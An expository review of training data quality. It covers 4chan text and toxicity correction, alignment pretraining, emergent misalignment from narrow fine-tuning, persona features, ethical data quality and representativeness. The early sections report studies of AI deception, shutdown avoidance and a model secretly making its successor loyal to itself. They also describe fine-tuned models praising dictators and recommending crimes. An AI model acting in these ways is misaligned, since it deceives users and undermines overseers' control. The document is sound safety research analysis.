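The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained without it before correction, but less toxic after every correction method. The difference after correction was small for supervised fine-tuning and large for DPO and steering. Strong steering produced the lowest toxicity score but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, while weak steering had almost no such effect. With steering, the benefit of including 4chan text was greatest at about 10 percent of the training data and shrank as the share rose further.

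Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model represents concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity, and because it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of concept $i$ as its largest overlap with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} \, |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each $v$ is a direction of length 1. If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, informal speech, steering away from one also disturbs the other. In a miniature model built for the purpose, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the researchers added examples of it. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity identified toxic text more accurately after training with 4chan posts. A model that has met plenty of toxic text seems to represent toxicity more distinctly, which makes it easier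 to suppress.

One weakness of the experiment is that the mixtures with 4chan posts were larger. Keeping the amount of C4 constant ensured that the toxic text did not displace clean text, but some of the benefit could come from having more text of any kind. The models were also small, and Li and colleagues say developers would have to find the best proportion for their own models by experiment.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model picks up its behaviour from what people write about AI. They tested for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against what a model's developers and users want, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. The first received ordinary web text. For the second, they replaced most discussion of AI, about 9 percent of the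 pretraining documents, with other text from the same corpus. The third and fourth received the ordinary text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents, written by language models. The third model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the fourth's showed them behaving well.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation where the model could choose an aligned or a misaligned action. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can secretly make the successor loyal to the current model. The researchers had based the synthetic documents on the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, and held out the other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, to see whether the effects would generalise.

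| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions for which the model had seen no matching documents. The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. Choosing at random would give 50 percent, so the rise from 45 to 51 percent does not show a clear preference for misaligned actions. On the textbook questions there was no rise. The lower scores after filtering are better evidence that ordinary writing about AI has some bad influence. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each condition because of the cost, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting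 in the world.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

In the experiments on corpora, researchers mostly looked for effects related to what they had changed. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025) reports a less expected effect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues counted misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions and in 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6 percent figure is the better estimate of how widespread the behaviour was.

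Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code requested for an educational purpose, such as a course on security. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither produced the effect. The effect therefore does not come from training on code or from the flaws alone. It seems to depend on the model giving someone harmful code that they did not ask for.

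The educational control does not work equally well on every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on an open model with 14 billion parameters and found misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 percent of samples after training on insecure code, and in 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version. The educational framing therefore did not reduce misalignment and may have increased it. Nadaf detected a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training, but it did not appear in the model's answers.

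The effect also occurs outside code. In an OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it and then generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, a model wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot when checking data by eye, had a slightly stronger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

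Wang and colleagues use personas to explain why fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject also changes its answers on others. Personas are the kinds of speaker that a model learns to imitate from its pretraining text. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely. The model could learn each wrong answer separately, but shifting towards a character who gives bad advice makes all of them more likely at once. Such a character also has opinions about crime and power, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

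To look for such a shift, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many components, some of which people can interpret. One component responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and its activity rose in all the misaligned models. Artificially increasing that activity in the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and reducing it in the misaligned models suppressed them. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation that the component affects behaviour.

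Nadaf's experiments on the smaller model also support the persona explanation. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf identified how the model's internal activity differed when the same responses were attributed to a reckless speaker rather than a cautious one. Blocking that difference throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking an equally large random part of the network's activity changed nothing. However, the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may partly explain why misalignment did not spread.

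Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. This may contribute in some models, but it is not necessary for the effect. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly misaligned to a similar degree. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart, as well as making its usual character darker.

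Misaligned personas may come from pretraining text, but the form of that text seems to affect whether training on it causes misalignment. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most closely connected with the relevant components, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as synthetic pairs of instructions and responses did. A likely reason is that a story teaches a model how villains talk, whereas an instruction with a harmful response teaches it how to answer a user. A filter based only on subject matter would treat the two in the same way.

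### The limits of "garbage in, garbage out"

Wang and colleagues tested how the share of bad data affects a model by mixing correct and incorrect examples in different proportions, keeping the total at 6,000. With health advice, misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the answers were wrong. With code, it took 75 percent, and the effect was still mild. At 5 percent bad data, the models showed no misaligned behaviour in the test, but the component associated with dubious characters was already considerably more active, a change that a developer who tested only the model's answers would have missed. Keeping bad data below 25 percent doesn't guarantee safety either, since Wang and colleagues note that other researchers have deliberately corrupted models with much smaller fractions.

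The timing of the data matters as well as its share. Tice and colleagues trained one model with their stories of well-behaved AI added only in the last 1 percent of base training, using about a tenth as much synthetic text as for a model that received the stories throughout. After the same later training, the first model chose the misaligned action in 15.2 percent of cases, compared with 13.2 percent for the second. One could not predict from the number of documents that the smaller addition would have nearly as much effect.

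Fine-tuning on good data can also make a model behave worse. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and mildly misaligned after only five to ten steps of fine-tuning on harmless human-written text. They describe this part of their work as preliminary. Even so, it means that a fault after fine-tuning does not prove that the fine-tuning data was faulty.

Later training can quickly reverse some of the effects of bad data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model that insecure code had made misaligned on 120 examples of secure code, and almost no misaligned answers remained. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing them to 0.5 percent, but the model trained on it was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. The health advice had mostly suppressed the broad misbehaviour and left more of what the model had learned from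 the insecure code. Nadaf found something similar when trying to remove the misaligned tendency by editing a model's parameters. After the most precise of three attempts, the same artificial push as before brought the behaviour back.

Other effects of pretraining survive extensive later training. Tice and colleagues trained their four models on the same 2.15 million example conversations, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action in 34 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for the model pretrained with good examples. This is a somewhat unfair test of later training, because the safety examples used in that training were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, while the test was about deception and the pursuit of power. The model pretrained on stories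 of misaligned AI had scored worst before the later training, but afterwards it did better than the one pretrained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues, citing Li and colleagues, suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already learned to represent it.

The age of training data also affects a model's performance. Longpre and colleagues pretrained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022, then fine-tuned them on tasks from particular years. Even when the fine-tuning data came from the same year as the test, models did worse if their pretraining data was older or newer. Each year of mismatch in pretraining lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points on their measure, compared with 2.8 points for each year of mismatch in fine-tuning. Cleaning the data would not have helped, because older documents can be free of errors and still be out of date.

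How far a developer can rely on later training to correct a fault therefore depends on the kind of fault. A few hundred good examples may remove a conspicuous change that a short fine-tuning run has just caused. They are less likely to correct what a model learned from hundreds of billions of tokens, or to supply what it failed to learn from them. A model that passes a test after correction may still have the underlying tendency.

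Harmful examples can also be useful if the model learns that they are harmful. The control with educational code suggests this, although it failed in Nadaf's smaller model. Li and colleagues tested a more direct method from earlier research, in which developers label each piece of pretraining text as toxic or non-toxic and later ask the model for non-toxic text. On ToxiGen, this gave a toxicity score of 18.99, compared with 41.40 for the uncorrected model without 4chan text. It hardly helped on another set of prompts, chosen because they tend to provoke toxic replies, where the scores were 30.09 and 31.15.

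Many of the successful documents in the experiment by Tice and colleagues described an AI system that considers a harmful action, explains what is wrong with it and decides against it. A filter that removed every mention of AI misconduct would have removed these documents too. Removing the subject altogether lowered the share of misaligned choices only to 31 percent, perhaps because the model then had few examples of any conduct, good or bad, in such situations.

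Context is less useful when the information itself is dangerous. A warning on instructions for making a weapon does not make them less usable. Tice and colleagues cite earlier work which found that thorough filtering can keep a model ignorant of particular technical subjects. Their example of dangerous information is detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching. They still consider filtering important for such material, even though adding good examples worked better for general conduct.

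## What ethical data quality is, and the argument for measuring it

The experiments on toxic text, insecure code and stories about AI evaluated data by how a model behaved after training on it. People also object to datasets for reasons this test doesn't measure. Adding 4chan posts may make a small model easier to correct, but the people who wrote the posts, or the people they insulted, may still object to that use. Ethical data quality covers such objections, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

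### Four meanings of the phrase

Harmful content is material that insults, degrades or endangers people, such as abuse or instructions for making a weapon. A reader can find it by examining the data alone. Representation concerns which groups the data includes and in what numbers, so judging it requires comparing the dataset with some outside population.

Ethical quality can also refer to how developers obtained the data. This includes whether the people who supplied it agreed to its use, whether anyone deceived them, and how much the annotators earned.

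Finally, ethical quality can refer to the conduct recorded in the data. A log of human driving includes speeding as well as stopping for pedestrians, and a model that learns to imitate the log may learn both. *Ethical behavior in humans and machines* (Hagendorff, 2020) centres on this meaning and proposes selecting training data by how ethically sound the recorded behaviour is. Judging recorded conduct is different from looking for harmful content, because a fraudster's email may be polite in every line and a court report on a violent crime may rightly include disturbing material.

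Bias, privacy and legality are more familiar terms that overlap with these four meanings but do not replace them. Bias is a systematic error or imbalance that disadvantages a group. Privacy concerns information about identifiable people, and legality concerns what the law in a particular place permits. Each cell of the table gives a case where one of the four meanings differs from one of these terms.

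| Meaning | Bias | Privacy | Legality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Text that insults every group equally is still abusive | An insult may reveal nothing about anyone | Much abusive writing is legal to publish |
| Representation | A dataset with the right share of each group can have prejudiced labels | Adding people from a small group may expose them to identification | The law may not require a speech dataset to include a local dialect |
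| How the data was obtained | Data taken without consent can cover every group well | A novelist may object to training on a published book that contains nothing private | The law may permit a use that nobody agreed to |
| Recorded conduct | Speeding may be equally common in every group of drivers | A driving log without names still records speeding | Refusing to let another driver merge may be legal but inconsiderate |

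A dataset can be ethically good in one way and bad in another. A company that photographs only paid volunteers may have everyone's consent but hardly any pictures of old people. If it copies photographs from the web instead, it may get a much wider range of faces, but without anyone's consent.

### The argument from fitness for use

The main argument for including ethical properties in data quality starts from the standard definition:

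1. The quality of data is its fitness for use.
2. Uses that affect people carry ethical requirements. A lender, for example, should treat applicants fairly.
3. Some properties of the data help decide whether a use meets these requirements.
4. Those properties therefore belong to data quality.

The third premise is well supported in the cases of harmful content and representation, since changing either can alter a model's behaviour. The first premise is the weak point because it doesn't specify whose use counts. Wang and Strong took "fitness for use" from research on product quality, where the consumer is the judge. That makes sense for a kettle, because the buyer is usually the one who suffers if it is faulty. With data, the user and the person harmed are often different people, such as a lender and a rejected applicant.

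The argument therefore depends on a further assumption, that fitness for use includes the requirements other people can reasonably make of the use. We judge some things this way. A lorry with bad brakes is unfit for the road even if its owner cares only about cheap deliveries. The vocabulary of quality management also allows this assumption. IAEA's *The definition of Quality as consensually agreed by 2005 (ISO 9000)* defines a requirement as a need or expectation that is "stated, generally implied or obligatory", and implied requirements include the customary expectations of "other interested parties". A rejected applicant is surely an interested party. But the definition only allows organisations to include ethical requirements, and they can still choose a narrower list.

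Some technical frameworks already treat representation as part of data quality. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) includes demographic variety under representativeness, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) counts biases among the defects that good data should not have.

In *Ethical Dimensions for Data Quality*, Firmani, Tanca and Torlone (2019) argued that good data quality is an ethical requirement, because nobody could trust information without it, and that data must also meet an ethical standard before we can call it good. They proposed adding an "Ethics Cluster" of four dimensions to an existing framework. Fairness is the absence of bias, and diversity is the degree to which a dataset represents different kinds of objects. Transparency is the ability to see which aspects of the data determine a result, using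 provenance records and explanations. Data protection means securing data, algorithms and models against unauthorised access.

Combining datasets affects these dimensions differently. If one source has too many men and another too many women, the combination may be balanced, so Firmani and colleagues recommend judging fairness and diversity on the data that developers finally use. But adding a source can't improve privacy, and linking two anonymous datasets may identify people. Developers who check each source separately could therefore reject a useful combination or approve a dangerous one.

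Firmani and colleagues also have a practical reason for wanting ethical dimensions. The producer of a dataset and the organisation that uses it share responsibility for the results, and they can divide that responsibility sensibly only if the producer certifies the data. In 2019 producers could give such guarantees for timeliness but not for most ethical dimensions. Privacy was a partial exception because differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result.

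The cluster covers only part of what ethical quality can mean. Fairness and diversity deal with representation, and provenance records may describe how someone obtained the data, but consent is not one of the four dimensions. Firmani and colleagues called fair methods of collection "an almost unstudied topic". *A Conceptual Model for Context Awareness in Ethical Data Management* (Quintarelli, Schreiber and colleagues, 2025), which Tanca also co-wrote, still lists the same four dimensions.

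### Fairness in official statistics

National statistical offices have long used quality frameworks, and they increasingly use machine learning to process surveys and other records. In *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, Schenk and Kern (2024) propose that these offices treat fairness as a separate quality dimension, alongside accuracy, timeliness and cost-effectiveness. Schenk and Kern think that leaving fairness to lawyers and ethics committees narrows the range of groups that anyone checks for problems. Groups protected by law are an obvious place to start, but the data may reveal other groups to check.

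Schenk and Kern's main example uses German employment records from 2010 to 2016. A model predicted whether newly unemployed people would stay unemployed for more than a year. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of long-term cases and the share of other cases that it identified correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.667 on the test data overall, but its scores ranged from 0.417 to 0.8 across 48 groups defined by citizenship, gender, age and region. The scores varied most among people without German citizenship.

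Some of this variation is probably due to chance, because some of the groups are small. In a group of 50 people, ten of them long-term unemployed, a model with a true balanced accuracy of 0.667 could easily score anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.83. Schenk and Kern acknowledge the problem, though all but three of their groups had more than 50 people. Uneven scores also do not prove that the data is at fault, since unemployment may be harder to predict in some groups, but they give an office a reason to investigate that it would not get from the overall score.

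The same is true of changes over time. When Schenk and Kern trained a new model on each year's records and tested it on the next year's, overall performance hardly changed, but the gap between non-German and German job seekers in the share of long-term cases the model missed grew considerably.

Schenk and Kern also describe how ordinary data processing can cause unfairness without prejudice. A program that removes unusual records may delete members of a small minority because few other people resemble them. A program that matches records by name may fail more often for people whose names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. If a strict annotator happens to label most of the records from one group, a model trained on those records will learn that group membership predicts the label. Schenk and Kern therefore suggest that statistical offices count how many records each group loses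 at each step and publish the large losses. Later users can then see who is missing from the data, which matters because an office cannot foresee every use of it.

This is a strong argument for measuring fairness between groups, partly because anyone who wants accurate statistics, even a sceptic, should want to know where the statistics are inaccurate. It gives much less support for measuring consent, because a dataset can serve every group equally well even if nobody agreed to be in it.

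### Two identical datasets

Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on a file of 10,000 chest X-rays and diagnoses. Every patient may have agreed to this use of their X-ray, or the hospital may never have asked. The file contains the same values in either case, so the same training procedure, run with the same random settings, produces the same model.

Let $D_1$ be the file gathered with consent and $D_2$ the one gathered without it. For any metric $q$ that takes only the values in a file as its input,

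$$D_1 = D_2 \;\Rightarrow\; q(D_1) = q(D_2).$$

No formula applied to the values can distinguish the two files. Benchmark scores can't either, because the two models are the same. The hospital could add a "consent" column, but if every row in both files is marked "yes", the files are still identical, even though the column is false in one of them. Consent is a fact about the history of the data, so a metric for it needs evidence of that history as well as the values.

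This alone does not exclude consent from data quality, because accuracy also depends on facts outside the file. If two towns had identical address lists and half the people in one town had moved away, that town's list would be much less accurate. But the inaccuracy would affect what someone could do with the list, since letters sent to the old addresses would not reach the people who had moved. The lack of consent does not change the diagnoses that the hospital's model gives.

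One widely used definition seems to exclude consent for another reason. ISO 9000 defines quality as the degree to which an object's *inherent* characteristics fulfil requirements, and NATO's terminology entry *quality* attributes the same wording to the data quality standard ISO 8000-2. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Quality characteristic* quotes a note in the 2015 edition of ISO 9000 that excludes characteristics someone assigns to an object, such as its price. Consent resembles price in that nobody could discover it by examining the object. But the hospital can't later change whether it asked the patients before using their X-rays, as it could change a price. The ISO data quality model is also less strict about excluding history than this note suggests. The model's characteristics, as listed in *Unfolding Data Quality Dimensions in Practice* (2025), include traceability, which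 requires an audit trail of access to the data and changes to it.

Fitness for use covers consent only when the lack of it creates a practical risk. A developer might say that data used without consent is unfit because a court could order its deletion or patients could stop trusting the hospital. These are good practical reasons to ask for consent, but they would no longer apply if the use were legal and nobody ever found out.

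Another approach, taken in Floridi's *Information Quality* (2013), is to distinguish the purpose for which someone produces information from the purposes for which others later use it, and to score its quality separately for each. British postcodes are excellent for sorting mail but less good for navigation, because one code can cover up to 100 properties. From 1946 to 1972, American Social Security cards carried a notice that they were not for identification, but identifying people is now one of the main uses of Social Security numbers. The hospital's X-rays, which doctors took to diagnose patients, have also acquired a second purpose. They would score highly for it, because Floridi's approach measures how well they serve the new purpose, not whether the patients permit it.

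The best argument for fitness for use is that people consent to a particular use. Training on their X-rays without permission may therefore wrong them again, after the hospital wronged them by copying the files. If so, asking permission is one of the ethical requirements on the use, which the second premise already includes. This seems right to me for consent, but the argument doesn't cover a wrong that was complete before the use began.

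For example, in *How Data Quality Determines AI Fairness*, Brandner, Mahlow and colleagues examined what three companies selling automated job interviews disclosed about their training data. None disclosed the pay or working conditions of the annotators who labelled it. Bad conditions may lead to careless labels, which would make the data less fit for use. But Brandner and colleagues also ask whether a system free of bias could be fair if the people who labelled its data were treated unethically. In such a case, only the annotators would be wronged, because the system would treat job applicants well, and a quality check would find no fault in the labels.

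To include such cases, the argument must also assume that data is ethically worse if its makers wronged someone in producing it, even if this made no difference to the data or the model. Many people would accept this moral claim, but the definition of data quality doesn't support it. A critic could reply that a stolen bicycle rides as well as one from a shop, and we don't say it is of lower quality. Some coffee buyers, however, want to know what the pickers earned as well as how the coffee tastes. They usually look for two separate labels, which suggests that we can take a product's history seriously without combining it with other kinds of quality in a single grade.

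### Does ethics belong to data at all?

Some critics would say that only people and institutions, not data, act rightly or wrongly. The same staff records could help a company promote people fairly or find union members to dismiss. Quality management often treats ethics as a matter of how the organisation behaves. According to ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026*, the new edition of the main standard for quality management systems addresses ethical behaviour in its requirements.

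Quintarelli and colleagues give an example in which the ethical treatment of data depends on its purpose. A company choosing which clerks to promote to manager can rank them by performance if it aims for equality. If it aims for equity, which takes account of people's different circumstances, it may first need to rebalance the data by gender.

This objection rules out both a permanent ethical score and a permanent completeness score for a dataset, since the completeness of the pump log depended on what the log was for. An ethical assessment can state the purpose it applies to. Datasets also pass between institutions, and the last institution to receive one can hardly act responsibly without information about where the data came from or whom it leaves out.

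The critics are right that good data cannot justify a bad use. In *Data Quality Dimensions for Fair AI*, Quaresmini and Primiero (2023) oppose classifying people's gender from photographs, but suggest how to improve programs that do it. They would add labels, because a list with only "male" and "female" is incomplete for non-binary people. They would also record when each label applied, because a transgender person's label may be right at one time and wrong at another. These changes could reduce errors in a system that someone is going to use anyway, but they don't answer the objection that nobody should infer gender from a face.

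Others would leave the matter to the law, which already regulates discrimination and personal data. Where the law is strict, a separate ethical metric may duplicate work. But laws differ between countries, and a company can comply with all of them and still have data that works badly for a group no statute mentions. Legal duties also need measurement, since a rule that training data must represent the people affected is hard to enforce if nobody has checked how many of them are in the data.

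### Separate measures instead of a wider definition

A more difficult objection is that calling a dataset "high quality" conveys very little if the term covers missing values, annotators' wages, insults and consent. These parts of quality can conflict. Firmani and colleagues note that diversity may require more sources, while trust, an older dimension of quality, favours a few reputable ones, and that removing identities to protect people makes the data less transparent. A single score would hide how such conflicts were resolved.

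Quaresmini and Primiero apply the existing terms completeness, consistency and timeliness to problems of fairness rather than introduce new ones. This works when the ethical problem is also a defect in the labels, but the terms fit poorly with problems such as the underpayment of annotators.

In *Experience* (2025), Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues proposed reporting balance and documentation alongside the technical measures. They assessed accuracy, completeness and consistency with ISO metrics, balance with four indices, and documentation with a checklist of the information it should contain. They summarised the results for each dataset in an "Extended Data Brief" and added labels for six ethical risks, including unfair outcomes and difficulty in tracing the cause of harm.

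One of the balance indices, the Simpson index, works as follows. If an attribute has $m$ categories and $f_i$ is the share of records in category $i$, then

$$S = \frac{1}{m-1}\left(\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i^2} - 1\right).$$

The index is 1 when all categories are equally common and approaches 0 as one category takes over. In Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, 67 percent of the people are men and 33 percent are women, so the index is about 0.79. In a German credit dataset, 4 percent of the borrowers are foreign workers, so the index is about 0.08. Rondina and colleagues treat values below 0.3 as a warning.

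Rondina and colleagues tested the scheme on eight datasets that researchers often use to study fairness. Completeness was high, but on average 65 percent of the information on the documentation checklist was missing. For the credit dataset, only a quarter was available. Technical scores alone would have given a much more favourable impression. Eight datasets are too few for a general estimate, and the team had no direct input from experts in the fields concerned. They present the work mainly as a feasibility test.

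Separate measures make it easier to see what is wrong with a dataset, but the risk labels partly undo this. The label for unfair outcomes combines technical quality with balance, so a very unbalanced dataset can get a lower risk score because it has few missing values. The balance index is also highest when groups have equal shares, which may not be what the dataset's use requires. If 4 percent of all borrowers are foreign workers, a dataset with 4 percent foreign workers matches the population but still triggers the warning.

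Like the lineage and traceability metrics, the documentation score is limited because it counts only whether information is available. A dataset would get the same score on an item about consent whether its documentation showed that everyone had consented or that no one had.

The disagreement with Firmani and colleagues is partly about wording. Rondina and colleagues describe balance and documentation as complements to data quality, but in their conclusion they write of expanding its dimensions. Both groups want the additional information. Widening the definition of data quality to include representation seems reasonable, because an unrepresentative dataset often fails technically as well. I think it is clearer to report consent and working conditions separately, since the strongest reason to care about them doesn't depend on what the data can do.

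Either approach could encourage box-ticking. A developer with 670 records of men and 330 of women could raise the Simpson index from 0.79 to 1 by deleting 340 records of men, without adding any data on women. Publishing the number of records in each group next to the index would expose this trick, but not all others. Without scores, companies can still make claims that applicants can't check. myInterview, one of the interview companies that Brandner and colleagues examined, said that its models learned from a "team of diverse psychologists across the world" but gave no details of their training or backgrounds.

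## Representativeness: which population, and in what proportions

A credit dataset with 4 percent foreign workers may match the lender's customers exactly and still contain too few foreign workers for a model to learn from. Auditors could therefore disagree about whether it is representative, depending on whether they define the term as matching the population's proportions or as having enough examples of each group.

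### Four senses of the word

Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, call "representative" a suitcase word, one that holds several meanings. Four of these matter for training data.

The best-known meaning is a miniature of the population, with every group at its true share. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær proposed sampling of this kind to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, and some members thought it dangerous to replace a full count with a calculation. For training data, the relevant population is the target population, the people or cases on which the developers want the system to work. A simple measure of how far a sample departs from it is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the shares:

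$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} |s_k - p_k|$$

Here $s_k$ is group $k$'s share of the sample and $p_k$ its share of the population. If a minority makes up 10 percent of the population but 3 percent of the sample, $d$ is $(0.07 + 0.07)/2$, or 0.07. To match the population, the developer would have to replace 7 percent of the records with records from the minority.

A sample with a distance of zero can still be too small, or fail to match the population on combinations of attributes. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a sample of ten people that includes one member of the minority has a distance of zero. For combinations, suppose half of a population is female, half is over 60, and age and sex are unrelated. A sample made up equally of young women and old men has a distance of zero for sex and zero for age. But it contains no old women or young men, so the distance for the four combinations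 is 0.5.

Coverage requires only that every relevant group is present. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, compare coverage to Noah's Ark, where the proportions on board need not match those outside. In the strictest sense, one X-ray of a child covers children, but no model could learn from it what children's lungs look like. Developers who want a system to work for everyone need enough cases from each group for reliable learning, whatever the group's share. Chasalow and Levy give the example of "user-representative" datasets, which contain equal numbers from each subgroup of users.

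A sample can represent people by resembling them or, as a politician does, by standing for their interests. Chasalow and Levy use the history of American crop statistics to show how these two aims can conflict. From the 1860s, the Department of Agriculture relied on volunteer reporters, whom it valued because they judged crops better than their neighbours did. Their reports had accuracy problems, and the department eventually switched to random samples of farms. The sampled farmers were more typical, but they had no lasting relationship with the department, and the government wanted the figures more for its own planning than for farmers' use. Similarly, a dataset could accurately reflect a city's tenants and still be used only for their landlords' benefit.

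Researchers who publish datasets use several of these senses. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two leading conferences in 2021. At NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, 61 percent of the papers used the coverage sense and 14 percent used the miniature sense. At ICCV, a computer vision conference, the figures were 84 and 31 percent. Twelve papers called their data representative without any justification. The EU's AI Act uses the phrase "sufficiently representative" without specifying which sense applies.

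The choice can affect both a model's average error and how much its predictions differ between groups. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained models to predict income from US census records, using samples of about 31,000 Californians. Proportional samples kept the state's proportions of age, sex and race. Coverage samples included more people with few close matches in the data, and so spread more evenly over the different kinds of people. When tested on other Californians, the proportional sample had the lower average error (0.79, compared with 0.83). With the coverage sample, predictions differed less between White people, who make up 62 percent of the records, and Native Americans, who make up 0.9 percent. The difference was also smaller when the researchers took actual income into account.

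The coverage sample also gave better predictions in 41 of the 50 other places tested (the remaining states and Puerto Rico). Developers therefore have a reason to prefer a miniature if they know exactly where people will use a model, and coverage if they don't. But this way of sampling for coverage helps a marginalised group only if its members have unusual records, because otherwise the method won't pick them out.

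### How a group's error depends on its numbers

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the effect of a group's numbers on its error. If $n_g$ is the number of training examples from group $g$ and $n$ is the total, then

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,p}} + \frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,q}} + \delta_g .$$

The first term falls as the group's own examples increase, and the second falls as the whole dataset grows, whichever group the new examples come from. The last term, $\delta_g$, is error that no amount of data removes. The constants $\sigma_g$ and $\tau_g$ set the size of the first two terms, and $p$ and $q$ determine how quickly they shrink. For example, a model might learn most of what it needs about tumours from all patients, but learn how tumours look on dark skin only from patients with dark skin. If group membership made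 no difference to the task, $\sigma_g$ would be zero and only the total number of examples would matter.

The population's average error weights each group by its share of the population, $\gamma_g$. With a fixed total and the same $p$ and $q$ for every group, the average is lowest when group $g$'s share of the training data is

$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}} .$$

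Suppose a developer can collect 10,000 records and a minority makes up 10 percent of the population. Assume that each group's excess error is one over the square root of its number of records, so that $\sigma_g = 1$ and $p = 1/2$. The other two terms are the same for every split of the records, so we can ignore them when comparing splits.

| Split | Minority records | Minority error | Majority error | Population average |
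|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.011 | 0.0126 |
| Lowest average | 1,877 | 0.023 | 0.011 | 0.0123 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.0141 |

The average error is lowest when the minority supplies about 19 percent of the records, nearly twice its share of the population. At the proportional split, adding a minority record lowers the minority's error 27 times as much as adding a majority record lowers the majority's, because the slope of $1/\sqrt{n}$ is proportional to $n^{-3/2}$ and $9^{3/2} = 27$. The majority's error has only nine times the weight in the average, so replacing a majority record with a minority one lowers the average error.

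Compared with the proportional split, this split improves the average by only about 3 percent, but it lowers the minority's error by 27 percent and raises the majority's by about 5 percent. Even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should therefore oversample the minority. The equal split helps the minority much more but makes the average 12 percent worse than under the proportional split. Whether that trade-off is fair depends on how much weight the worse-off group should get, which is a moral question.

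Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of the training data while keeping the total fixed, using photographs, images of skin lesions, book reviews, online course records and census data. Average error was nearly flat over a wide range of splits, while the errors of individual groups could change considerably, so a developer can often help a group without raising average error much. On some tasks, giving one group a very small share made results worse for everyone. With skin lesions, average error rose sharply when patients aged 55 or over supplied less than 20 percent of the images. Giving a scarce group's examples extra weight during training sometimes helped, but less than starting with a better mix of data.

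The 19 percent in the example depends on the square root, which was about right for the photographs, where the fitted values of $p$ were 0.47 and 0.54. In the other datasets $p$ was between 0.02 and 0.21, and with a $p$ of 0.2 the best share for the minority in the example would be about 14 percent. The best split is also difficult to estimate in advance. Rolf and colleagues used 5,000 book reviews to predict which split of a later collection of 40,000 would minimise the larger of the two genres' errors. Over ten attempts, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost nothing to 82 percent.

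Adding data from other groups can make a model worse, a possibility the formula also leaves out. In one set of 16,965 training images of skin lesions, 7,401 came from a single study and were all benign. The model did better on the other studies' images when it was trained without them, and the chance that it scored a malignant lesion higher than a benign one rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

### Evidence from faces and medical images

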